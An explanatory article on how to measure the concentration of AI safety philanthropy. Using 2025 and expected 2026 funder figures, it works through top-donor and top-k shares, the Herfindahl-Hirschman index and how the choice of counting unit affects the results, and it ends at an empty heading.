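# Measuring how concentrated AI safety philanthropy is: top shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number of funders

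## The data behind a concentration figure

AI safety philanthropy is charitable giving for work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It funds research on how to test and control AI systems, policy work, and courses and fellowships that bring new people into the field. Governments and AI companies also fund some of this work, but many independent research groups depend on grants. Alexander Berger, who runs the largest grantmaker in the field, argued in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that philanthropy has a role because governments will not move as fast and nobody should want AI companies to regulate themselves.

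The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, employs the staff who find and vet grants, but most of the money comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs some funds of its own. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has mostly distributed the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also gives to animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, is just starting to make grants in this area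 and may already rank second in 2026.

A field's funding is concentrated when a few funders supply most of it. This matters in AI safety because an organisation that gets most of its income from one funder is in trouble if that funder changes its mind. Good Ventures, for example, stopped funding some of the sub-causes that Coefficient Giving had supported, as 80,000 Hours reports. Many grantees therefore try to keep any one source to a minority of their budget, which is hard when there is so little money elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, gave this as one reason why good organisations still have funding gaps, in the discussion under Muehlhauser (2026), *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's fortunes both depend heavily on the value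 of AI companies.

Large funders also influence what people study. Coefficient Giving, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and argued that other funders could correct its blind spots. It said, for example, that it had been slow to see that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad a smaller fund had been paying for such research in the meantime. The funder's identity also matters in policy work, since a right-of-centre group is more persuasive with recognisably right-of-centre money behind it. The post is an appeal to prospective donors, so Coefficient Giving had a motive to stress how few other funders there are, but its admission about technical research is specific and unflattering.

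### Four choices before any arithmetic

A funder's *share*, s, is the amount it gives, x, divided by the total given in the field over the same period, X, so s = x / X. Shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The usual indices of concentration are calculated from these shares alone, so a doubtful decision about how to measure x or X affects the index without being visible in it. There are four such decisions.

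A concentration figure depends on what counts as a funder, which can be a person, a foundation or a grantmaking organisation. In AI safety, the organisation that chooses a grant is often spending someone else's money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation directed over $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. Counting by organisation credits all of that money to Coefficient Giving, while counting by donor splits it among several names. Counting by donor can also combine several funds into one funder, if the same donor is behind them. The figure also depends on what counts as philanthropy. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Including that commitment measures support for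 AI safety in a broader sense and lowers every foundation's share.

A concentration figure depends on which grants are counted, because few of these funders work only on AI safety and they define it differently. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, funds a good deal of AI research, but much of it is meant to make AI more capable or useful, and only a small part is safety work. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defence against biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. Longview reports over $75 million for 2025 in one place, a figure that covers all its causes, and over $60 million in another.

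Grants do not arrive evenly, so a concentration figure depends on the period chosen, even if a calendar year is the obvious choice. Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), reported that it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in August 2026 alone, compared with $351 million in the whole of 2025. Twelve-month windows ending in July and August 2026 would therefore give quite different pictures of the field. Multi-year awards, such as the $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, make this worse because an analyst can book them in a single year or spread them over the full term.

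A *commitment* is money a funder has promised or awarded, counted in full on the date of the award. A *disbursement* is money a funder has paid out in the period. The two amounts can differ widely. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes and had disbursed nearly $200 million, so it looks about four times as large when measured by commitments as by disbursements.

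Grantees also announce commitments. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a notice from an AI safety research group, covers "funding commitments" secured during 2025, so FAR.AI may not have received all the money that year. Some promised money never arrives. In October 2026, SFF publicly withdrew one of its grant recommendations after it had already paid an earlier, smaller grant to the same person. Commitments better record what funders decided, and they are mostly what funders publish, but disbursements matter more to a grantee that has to meet a payroll.

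### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The most convenient yearly figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. Manifund, a platform for small grants, publishes it and revises it every few weeks. The figures below are from the version of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars, and treat each grantmaking organisation or fund as one funder. Manifund does not publish shares, so the third column divides each 2025 figure by the total of $566.2 million.

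The smaller funders include the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools several donors' money for urgent gaps and which Coefficient Giving welcomed. Astralis also pools donors' money, with a focus on Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons runs joint grant rounds for a group of funders. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a foundation co-founded by the German investor Jan Beckers. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

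| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share of 2025 total | Expected 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 6.2% | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 |
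| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | – | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **100%** | **1,852** |

### How far to trust the table

The 2025 column is the more reliable of the two, but it combines different kinds of figures. For Coefficient Giving, Manifund added up the grants that two of its funds list under 2025 (other totals for that year exist, depending on what counts as AI safety). The SFF figure is based on recommended grants, and Manifund's own figure on donations through its platform. AISTOF publishes no yearly accounts, so its 15 is an estimate. Even published lists can change later. The 2025 total for one of the two Coefficient Giving funds dropped from $97.0 million in the second half of September 2026 and stood at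 $85.0 million by mid-October, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

Counting a missing figure as zero can also overstate the largest funder's share. Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and some of that may well belong to 2025. If the 2025 amount were $20 million, for example, Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72.2% to 69.8%. Manifund also leaves some funders out of the table, including the Future of Life Institute, whose eight grants for 2025 total $7.08 million, more than Manifund's own row. Adding that row alone would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 71.3%.

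Double counting, by contrast, lowers Coefficient Giving's measured share. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, and that money is probably counted in both funders' rows. Removing the repeat raises Coefficient Giving's share to 72.5%. The same money can also be counted in different years. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot is now a grantmaker with its own row. Manifund judges that such repeats should not change the broad picture, and the 2025 calculation supports this.

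Unpublished grants are harder to deal with, since outsiders don't know their size. Some are Coefficient Giving's own and would raise its share. Others come from individuals. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and none of them has a row under their own name. But the unpublished grants would have to be very large to matter much. The other seven funders with money in the 2025 column gave $157.2 million between them, and it would take another $252 million from funders other than Coefficient Giving to bring its share down to half. As far as 80,000 Hours could discover, private grants are only a small part of the total, though its main funder is Coefficient Giving, where the article's author used to work. The decimals in the share column are unreliable, but Coefficient Giving would keep its lead after any correction that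 now looks plausible.

The 2026 column is much less reliable because it mixes results with plans and guesses. SFF's 64 is nearly a result. Its main round produced recommendations worth $63.13 million, and three smaller rounds were still undecided at the start of November. Longview's 200 is a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, so its figure is a ceiling. Astralis had mobilised over $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million. Manifund based its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation on the $130 million or more in grants that the foundation was finalising in June. The foundation had still not published a list of recipients by November. BlueDot's and Manifund's numbers are extrapolated from the year so far to twelve months. The GTR figure represents €50 million over three to seven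 years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year.

Coefficient Giving's figure of 1,000 needs the most care because it makes up more than half of the column. Manifund's profile of the funder describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Coefficient Giving's 2026 job notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, supports that reading, as it gives a total of around $1 billion for the AI and biosecurity funds. But Manifund cites Muehlhauser's post for the number, and in that post the $1 billion is for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with more to come from other donors. In September Coefficient Giving reported that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI work in 2026, and it counted more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately. Because that statement is the latest and most exact, 1,000 is more likely to be too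 low for AI safety than too high.

### Trace, the fuller source

Trace, a database that Manifund opened in August 2026, lists individual grants. At launch it covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By 1 November Manifund put the total at $3.5 billion, with more than 4,900 grants and 800 funders. These totals cover all years together, so they are not directly comparable with either column of the table. Readers can use Trace to make the four choices themselves, for example by regrouping grants under another unit, dropping a cause or changing the window.

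Manifund compiles the records from funders' own grant lists, the tax filings of American nonprofits, recipients' announcements and an older donations database whose maintainer warns that its contents are preliminary. AI did most of the sorting by cause, and Manifund cautions that the labels may be wrong. These labels determine which grants count as AI safety funding, and mislabelling one $50 million grant distorts a concentration figure more than mislabelling a hundred small ones. Trace also holds many grants for other causes, such as animal welfare, which came with the data from Coefficient Giving and other funders. A user who forgets to filter them out will count Coefficient Giving's animal welfare grants as AI safety funding.

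Where a funder does not report its giving, Manifund enters its best guess and marks it as an estimate. A funder's figures can depend heavily on these estimates. For example, Trace lists AISTOF's lifetime total as $47 million, but only 9% of that is individual grants, and the 2025 figure is the same estimated $15 million as in the table.

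## Top-donor share and top-k share

The *top-donor share* is the largest funder's share of all the money given in the field. Coefficient Giving's 72.2% for 2025 is an example. The *top-k share* is the combined share of the k largest funders, where the analyst chooses k. To calculate it, rank the shares from largest to smallest, so that s₁ belongs to the largest funder, and add up the first k of them:

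top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

With k = 1 this is just the top-donor share.

The measure comes from industrial economics, where economists call it the concentration ratio and most often apply it to the market shares of the four or eight largest firms. Some industry analysts call a market highly concentrated when four firms hold more than 70% of it. AI safety funding is well above that threshold, but the threshold was meant for sellers who might raise their prices, and a funder is more like a buyer. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer.

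These are the top-k shares for both columns of the funder table, with k from one to five:

| Largest funders counted | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 72.2% | 54.0% |
| Top two | 82.8% | 67.5% |
| Top three | 89.0% | 78.3% |
| Top four | 94.3% | 83.7% |
| Top five | 97.0% | 89.1% |

In 2025 the top three funders were Coefficient Giving, Longview and SFF, which accounted for $504 million of the $566.2 million total. In the 2026 column they are Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, with $1,450 million of $1,852 million. A top-k share does not show that the funders in the top k have changed, so it helps to name them next to the percentage.

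### If the largest funder leaves

Both measures need little data. The top-donor share requires two numbers, the largest funder's giving and the field's total, and the top-three share requires four. How the smaller funders divide the rest does not affect either measure. An analyst who knows that private donors gave about $50 million in total does not need to identify them, as long as none of them ranks among the top k.

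The top-donor share is also the fraction of the field's money that would disappear if the largest funder left and nobody replaced it. In 2025 the other seven funders gave a combined $157.2 million, and they would have had to give 3.6 times as much to make up for the loss of Coefficient Giving. In 2026 the other funders are expected to give $852 million, and they would have to give about 2.2 times as much. That $852 million is more than the whole field received in 2025, so the top-donor share is best quoted with the dollar amounts.

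Lewars argues that a field is over-concentrated when no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one stopped funding it. Lewars also writes that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much as any other AI safety funder "in almost all cases". The table supports this. In 2025 the only exception among the other seven was Longview, which gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column has two exceptions among twelve, the OpenAI Foundation at a quarter and Longview at a fifth, but those two account for more than half of the money that does not come from Coefficient Giving. Lewars runs an advisory service for donors and acknowledges a conflict of interest in calling for more large funders, though the tenfold claim is easy to check.

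The calculation also depends on who exactly is leaving. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money makes up most of Coefficient Giving's row, became a second funder of SFF in 2026. According to Manifund, he is funding $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main round, and Tallinn is funding the rest. Moskovitz also appeared on an early list of Lightcone Commons funders, with about $5 million for the first round. If he stopped giving, about half of SFF's row would go too. Crediting all of Coefficient Giving's row and both of these sums to Moskovitz raises the top-donor share for 2026 from 54.0% to 55.8%. That is a small change for the field, but it might matter a good deal to SFF's grantees, since some of them may see SFF as their alternative to Moskovitz's money.

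### Different fields with the same share

The top-donor share doesn't show how the rest of the money is divided among the other funders. It is 40% in a field where three funders give 40%, 40% and 20% of the money, and also in a field where one funder gives 40% and sixty others give 1% each. A grantee that loses the largest funder in the first field can turn to another of the same size, while in the second it would have to approach dozens of small ones.

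The loss of a smaller funder can also do serious harm. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, supplied only a fairly small fraction of the money at the time, but Lewars recalls its collapse as "incredibly damaging".

The top-k share covers more funders than the top-donor share, but it doesn't show how giving is split among the top k. Suppose that three funders give 70%, 10% and 10% of a field's money, and small donors give the remaining 10%. In another field, the three largest funders give 30% each, and small donors again give 10%. The top-three share is 90% in both fields, but losing the largest funder would remove 70% of the money in the first and 30% in the second. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) distinguishes the two fields because it uses every funder's share.

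Quoting the top-donor share alongside the top-three share would expose this difference as well. The trouble is that the two can disagree about whether a field is becoming more concentrated. Here is an invented field over two years:

| | Funders' shares | Top one | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Year 2 | 40%, 35%, 15%, 10% | 40% | 75% | 90% |

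The field became less concentrated by the top-donor share but more concentrated by the top-two or top-three share, because the largest funder lost ground to a new rival while the smaller funders shrank or dropped out. Someone could therefore pick k = 1 to report good news or k = 3 to raise the alarm. An analyst can guard against this by choosing k before looking at the data, or by reporting several values. The choice of k does not affect the direction of the comparison if one year has the higher share at every k, as in the two columns of the funder table, where the 2025 figure is higher at every k until it reaches 100%.

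This was less clear in the summer of 2026, when Manifund expected Longview to give $350 million that year and had no row for Astralis. On those figures, the top-donor share fell from 72.2% in 2025 to 55.8% in 2026, but the top-three share barely changed, from 89.0% to 89.2%. Whether the field appeared to be getting much less concentrated therefore depended on which share a reader used.

Manifund had extrapolated the $350 million from the running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It doubled that increase to estimate a full year, and later cut the estimate to $200 million. That correction alone would have lowered the top-three share by only one point, to 88.3%. Most of the fall to 78.3% came from funders below third place, whose combined total rose from $193 million to $402 million as Manifund added Astralis and raised its estimates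 for SFF, AISTOF and Lightcone Commons.

The top-donor share fell only from 55.8% to 54.0% after these revisions because they nearly cancelled out. The cut to Longview's figure alone would have raised the share to 60.9%, but the additions further down the list lowered it again. The share can therefore stay almost the same even when the data are heavily revised.

The top-k share also depends on the number of funders. It is lowest when all funders are the same size, in which case it equals k divided by their number. Eight funders have money in the 2025 column and thirteen in the 2026 column, so the lowest possible top-five share is 62.5% for 2025 and 38.5% for 2026. With so few funders, the share for a large k is not very informative. At k = 8, the 2025 share would be 100% however evenly the eight had given.

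### Three totals for Coefficient Giving in 2025

Since Coefficient Giving dominates the table, an error in its row might seem able to ruin the whole calculation. There are at least three defensible totals for its AI safety giving in 2025. Its Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million. Coefficient Giving itself reported $351 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building, a description that does not mention policy work. Manifund's $409 million adds the 43 grants of the GCR Opportunities Fund ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks) to those of the AI fund. With every other row held fixed, the three totals give these shares:

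| Total used for Coefficient Giving | Top one | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $324.3m (one fund) | 67.4% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| $351m (its own statement) | 69.1% | 87.8% | 96.6% |
| $409m (two funds) | 72.2% | 89.0% | 97.0% |

The lowest total is about a fifth below the highest, but the top-donor share differs by only five percentage points. This is because the largest funder's money is also part of the field's total, so an error in it changes both the numerator and the denominator. A 1% change in the largest funder's amount moves its share by about s(1 − s) percentage points, where s is the share written as a fraction. At the 2025 share of 0.722, this is 0.20 points. The effect is greatest when s is one half, at 0.25 points, so the 2026 share of 54.0% is slightly more sensitive than the 2025 share.

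The $12 million cut to the GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total in Coefficient Giving's public database lowered the top-donor share only from 72.8% to 72.2%. Grants also appear in the database late. In July 2026 Manifund counted 184 grants under 2025 in the AI fund, five fewer than in November. These revisions are too small to change the overall result, but two people who consult the database a month apart may well get slightly different shares, so anyone who publishes a share from it should give the date they copied the figures.

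The $351 million figure has an advantage for comparisons between years because Coefficient Giving published it in the same post as its forecast of over $1 billion for 2026, and both figures cover the same programmes. In the funder table, the comparison is between a sum of listed grants and a forecast. With $351 million, the top-donor share falls by 15 points, from 69.1% to 54.0%, instead of the 18 points in the table.

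The drop in the top-donor share depends much more on the other funders than on Coefficient Giving. To keep its 2025 share of 72.2%, Coefficient Giving would have to give about $2.2 billion in 2026, more than twice what it has forecast. The share would also stay at 72.2% if the other funders gave $384 million in total instead of $852 million. They are unlikely to fall that far short, given SFF's results and the growth of Longview's running total in the first half of the year, but a smaller shortfall is quite possible. Without the OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million, for example, the top-donor share would be 62.4%.

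### Percentages quoted elsewhere

Writers also cite other percentages for the same funder, many without a denominator. Since early 2025, writers on AI safety funding have repeated that more than half of the philanthropic money, which excludes government and industry money, comes from Good Ventures. The claim came with a guess that groups Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about 25% of the philanthropic money, which implies that Good Ventures controlled about 75%. Neither figure came with a calculation.

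"More than half" is consistent with the 72.2% in the table, but the 72.2% includes money that Coefficient Giving directs for donors other than Good Ventures. These other donors supplied about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's funding across all causes in 2025, but it did not say how much of their money went to AI safety. If they also supplied a fifth of its AI safety funding, Good Ventures gave around $327 million of the $409 million, or 58% of the field's total.

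People also quote a figure of 80%, but this is the share of a single organisation's funding that often comes from Good Ventures, not a share of the whole field's funding. A field could have a top-donor share of 50% and still contain many organisations that get 80% of their income from the largest funder, if others received little or nothing from it.

In an October 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy came to about $9–15 billion in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. The appeal didn't give Coefficient Giving's share of this funding, but the organization later reported committing $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building, which would be 22–37% of the total.

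That is hard to reconcile with "more than half", which would be over $225 million even at the low end of the range. Some of the gap may be policy grants missing from the $168 million. The denominator is more doubtful, though, because it comes from applying a rounded multiple to a wide range. It also looks high next to Manifund's total of $566.2 million for 2025, when Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments. Either Coefficient Giving was counting many donors who are missing from Manifund's table, or the multiple of 20 was too low.

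Older estimates show how much the choice of denominator can change a share. In 2023 Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on AI safety, SFF about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, so Coefficient Giving's share among the three was 57%. A broader count for the same period adds roughly $65 million, about half of it the estimated cost of AI companies' own safety teams and the rest from industry funds, academic research and individual donors. Including that money lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 32%.

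## The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares of all n funders in a field:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index equals 1 if a single funder gives all the money. If n funders give equal amounts, it equals 1/n, so it is 0.5 for two equal funders and 0.01 for a hundred. Antitrust agencies square percentages instead of fractions, which multiplies the result by 10,000, so they would write 0.25 as 2,500 "points". Adajar, Berndt and Conti (2019), in *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration*, repeat a legend that American antitrust officials adopted this scale because they found squaring fractions frustrating.

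Because of the squaring, one large funder adds more to the index than several small funders that give the same amount between them. A funder with 40% of the money adds 0.16, while four funders with 10% each add only 0.04 in total. In the two invented fields with a top-three share of 90%, the HHI is about 0.51 where the three gave 70%, 10% and 10%, and about 0.27 where they gave 30% each. (The small donors who gave the last 10% add almost nothing in either case.)

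The HHI also combines the conflicting changes in the invented field whose top-donor share fell while its top-three share rose. It rises from 0.300 in the first year to 0.315 in the second, so by this measure the field became slightly more concentrated. This conclusion depends on accepting the weights that squaring produces. A grantee worried mainly about losing the largest funder would still prefer the second year, when that funder's share was smaller.

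The HHI is the expected share of the funder who gave a randomly chosen dollar. The chance that this dollar came from a particular funder is that funder's share of all the money given in the field, s. Multiplying that chance by the funder's share gives s², and adding up s² over all funders gives the HHI. Among the eight funders with money in the 2025 column, the average funder gave 12.5% of the total, but the average dollar came from a funder that gave 54.1%.

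A second interpretation comes from ecology, where the statistician Edward Simpson proposed the same formula in 1949 as a measure of diversity. If two dollars are drawn independently at random, the HHI is the probability that both came from the same funder. Adajar and colleagues use this to answer economists who call the squaring arbitrary. Their answer is only partly convincing. It gives squaring a clear meaning, but squaring is still a convention, because drawing three dollars would give a sum of cubes and nothing about philanthropy makes pairs special.

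### Hirschman's trade index and Herfindahl's steel index

Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, in a book on national power and foreign trade. He used it to measure how far countries' imports and exports were concentrated on a few trading partners, which is closer to a grantee's dependence on a few funders than most later uses of the index. His version was the square root of the sum of the squared shares. Herfindahl's (1950) doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, *Concentration In The Steel Industry*, used the sum without the root, which is now the standard form. Comparing figures with an older source requires checking which version it uses, since the 2025 value of 0.541 becomes 0.735 after taking the root.

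Some early writers did not credit Hirschman with the index. Rosenbluth's *Measures of Concentration* (1955) named only Herfindahl, a mistake Rosenbluth admitted a few years later. Others credited the statistician Corrado Gini, whose coefficient measures something else. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) quotes Hirschman's 1964 complaint that the index was named after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it. Adajar and colleagues believe that Herfindahl did not know of Hirschman's work, but Conversable Economist reports that Herfindahl's dissertation mentions it in a footnote.

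### The values for 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an HHI for AI safety funding, but anyone can calculate one from the funder table. This is the calculation for 2025:

| Funder | 2025 ($m) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 0.722 | 0.522 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 0.062 | 0.004 |
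| Macroscopic | 30 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 0.018 | under 0.001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 0.011 | under 0.001 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |
| **Total** | **566.2** | **1** | **0.541** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.522 of the 2025 index of 0.541, or 96%. The expected 2026 figures give an index of 0.330, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018 and Longview 0.012. Two dollars drawn at random had about a 54% chance of coming from the same funder in 2025, and have about a 33% chance in 2026. The 2026 index is as uncertain as the expected figures used to calculate it. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, whose $250 million is an estimate, would raise it to 0.416.

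With one funder this dominant, the HHI adds little to the top-donor share. If the largest funder has 72.2% of the money, the index must be between 0.522, the square of that share, and 0.599, its value if one other funder gave all the rest. The actual figure of 0.541 is near the bottom of this narrow range because seven funders gave the rest. In 2026, with a top-donor share of 54.0%, the index could be from 0.292 to 0.503, so the division of the remaining money matters more.

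It follows that an error in the largest row is serious. Adajar and colleagues warn that the shares of the largest firms must be accurate, and the three defensible totals for Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving show why:

| Total used for Coefficient Giving | Top-donor share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| $324.3m (one fund) | 67.4% | 0.480 |
| $351m (its own statement) | 69.1% | 0.501 |
| $409m (two funds) | 72.2% | 0.541 |

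Going from the highest total to the lowest reduces the top-donor share by about 7% of its value and the HHI by about 11%.

Small funders' individual amounts matter less to the HHI, as long as the total includes their money. AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $32.2 million between them in 2025. If an analyst knew only that combined figure and left out the four squared shares, the HHI would be only 0.001 lower. Leaving the $32.2 million out of the total as well would raise the HHI from 0.541 to 0.607.

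### Number of funders and inequality between them

A field can have a high HHI because it has few funders or because some funders give much more than others. Algebra can separate the two causes. Write μ for the mean amount per funder and σ for the standard deviation of the amounts (dividing by n, not by n − 1). The average squared amount is then μ² + σ², so the squared amounts add up to n(μ² + σ²). The field's total is nμ. The HHI is the sum of the squared amounts divided by the square of the total:

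HHI = n(μ² + σ²) / (nμ)² = (1 + σ²/μ²) / n

The ratio σ/μ is the coefficient of variation (CV), a standard measure of inequality that does not depend on the currency or the size of the field. So

HHI = (1 + CV²) / n

Rosenbluth gave this formula in a footnote in 1955. If all funders give the same amount, the CV is zero and the HHI is 1/n. The index rises with inequality if the number of funders stays the same, and falls as the number of funders grows if inequality stays the same.

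Rosenbluth thought economists should distinguish concentration from inequality. A measure of inequality can show that 10% of the firms control 95% of an industry, but that 10% might be one firm or a hundred. When a single firm controls the whole industry, concentration is at its maximum but inequality is zero, because there is no other firm to compare it with. Similarly, the Gini coefficient is zero both for one funder and for a thousand funders giving equal amounts.

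In 2025 the mean amount was $70.8 million and the standard deviation was $129.1 million, so the CV was 1.82. With eight funders, the formula gives an HHI of (1 + 1.82²) / 8, which is 0.541 using the unrounded CV. In the 2026 column the CV is almost the same, at 1.81, but there are thirteen funders. On this reading, nearly all of the fall in the HHI from 0.541 to 0.330 comes from the larger number of funders. If the CV had stayed at its 2025 level, the HHI with thirteen funders would have been 0.333.

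This result depends on who counts as a funder in 2025. Five funders in the 2026 column had either a zero or no figure for the year before. If all five are counted as 2025 funders that gave nothing, n is thirteen in both years. The 2025 HHI is still 0.541, because the square of zero is zero, but the CV for that year rises to 2.46. With n unchanged, the whole fall in the HHI comes from lower inequality.

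Both counts are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether a foundation that has not yet given anything is part of the field. The same change can therefore be described as more funders joining or as existing funders becoming more equal. Tiny funders cause a similar problem. Dropping the Long-Term Future Fund's $1.2 million from the 2025 column lowers the CV from 1.82 to 1.67 but raises the HHI only from 0.541 to 0.543. The HHI is much more robust than its division into the number of funders and the inequality among them. Some research on nonprofits uses a rescaled HHI that removes the effect of n, and that version is also sensitive to which funders are counted.

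Since the index reflects both the number of funders and how unequally they give, very different fields can have the same value. In one field, three funders give $6 million each. In another, one funder gives $10 million and eight others give $1 million each. Both fields receive $18 million, and the squared amounts add up to 108 in both (3 × 36, or 100 + 8), so each has an HHI of 108/18², or one third. But if the largest funder left, the first field would lose 33% of its money and the second 56%.

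The HHI for 2026 is 0.330, very close to one third, and the actual field looks much more like the second of these than the first. A reader cannot tell this from the HHI alone. The effective number of funders, which is 1 divided by the HHI, does not help because it is three for both fields. Quoting the HHI together with the top-donor share is safer.

### Counting two funders as one, or one as several

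If an analyst counts two funders with shares a and b as one, the index contains (a + b)² instead of a² + b². The difference is 2ab, so combining two funders raises the HHI by twice the product of their shares. Splitting one funder into two lowers it by the same amount. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US government's rules of thumb for judging mergers, uses this formula for companies. In its example, a firm with 20% of a market merges with a firm that has 5%, which adds 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 points, or 0.02 on the scale from 0 to 1.

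SFF's 2026 main round is a real case. Manifund puts Jaan Tallinn's part of it at $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz's at $29.03 million. Since Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, an analyst who counts by donor should move the $29.03 million to Coefficient Giving's row, which takes two steps:

1. Splitting SFF's $64 million into $29.03 million and $34.97 million lowers the HHI by 2 × (29.03/1,852) × (34.97/1,852), or about 0.0006. (The second amount is a little more than Tallinn's $34.10 million because the table's figure for SFF is slightly higher than the main round's total.)
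2. Joining the $29.03 million to Coefficient Giving's $1,000 million raises the HHI by 2 × (1,000/1,852) × (29.03/1,852), or about 0.0169.

The HHI for 2026 therefore rises from 0.330 to about 0.346. Merging all of SFF's row with Coefficient Giving's would give 0.367, but would wrongly credit Tallinn's money to Moskovitz. Also moving the roughly $5 million that Moskovitz tentatively offered for the first Lightcone Commons round raises the HHI from 0.346 to 0.349. Tallinn was on the same tentative list for $10 million, but combining that with Tallinn's SFF money does not change the third decimal place, because the product of two small shares is very small. An analyst short of time should therefore look for hidden links to the largest funder and ignore most other links.

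Counting by donor can also lower the index, and by much more. If donors other than Good Ventures supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety money in 2025, as they did across all its causes, they gave about $82 million of the $409 million. The 2025 HHI would then fall by roughly a third, from 0.541 to 0.374 if that money came from one donor, or to 0.353 if it came from a great many.

Longview is a smaller example of one row that stands for many donors, since it moves most of its money through recommendations to the donors it advises. Treating all of this as one funder's giving overstates concentration among donors, but by at most the amount Longview's row adds to the index, which is 0.011 in 2025 and 0.012 in 2026. If Longview's expected $200 million for 2026 came from ten donors giving $20 million each, the HHI would be 0.319 instead of 0.330. With countless small donors, it would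 be 0.318. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and its row adds only 0.003.

Counting Longview as one funder still makes sense for measuring who controls grant decisions, because a grantee that Longview's staff decide against may lose the support of several donors at once. It is misleading if the concern is that a donor might die, lose a fortune or take up another cause. Similarly, Moskovitz's money in SFF's round belongs with Coefficient Giving's in a count of fortunes, but not in a count of grant evaluators, because SFF has its own.

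### Funders missing from the table

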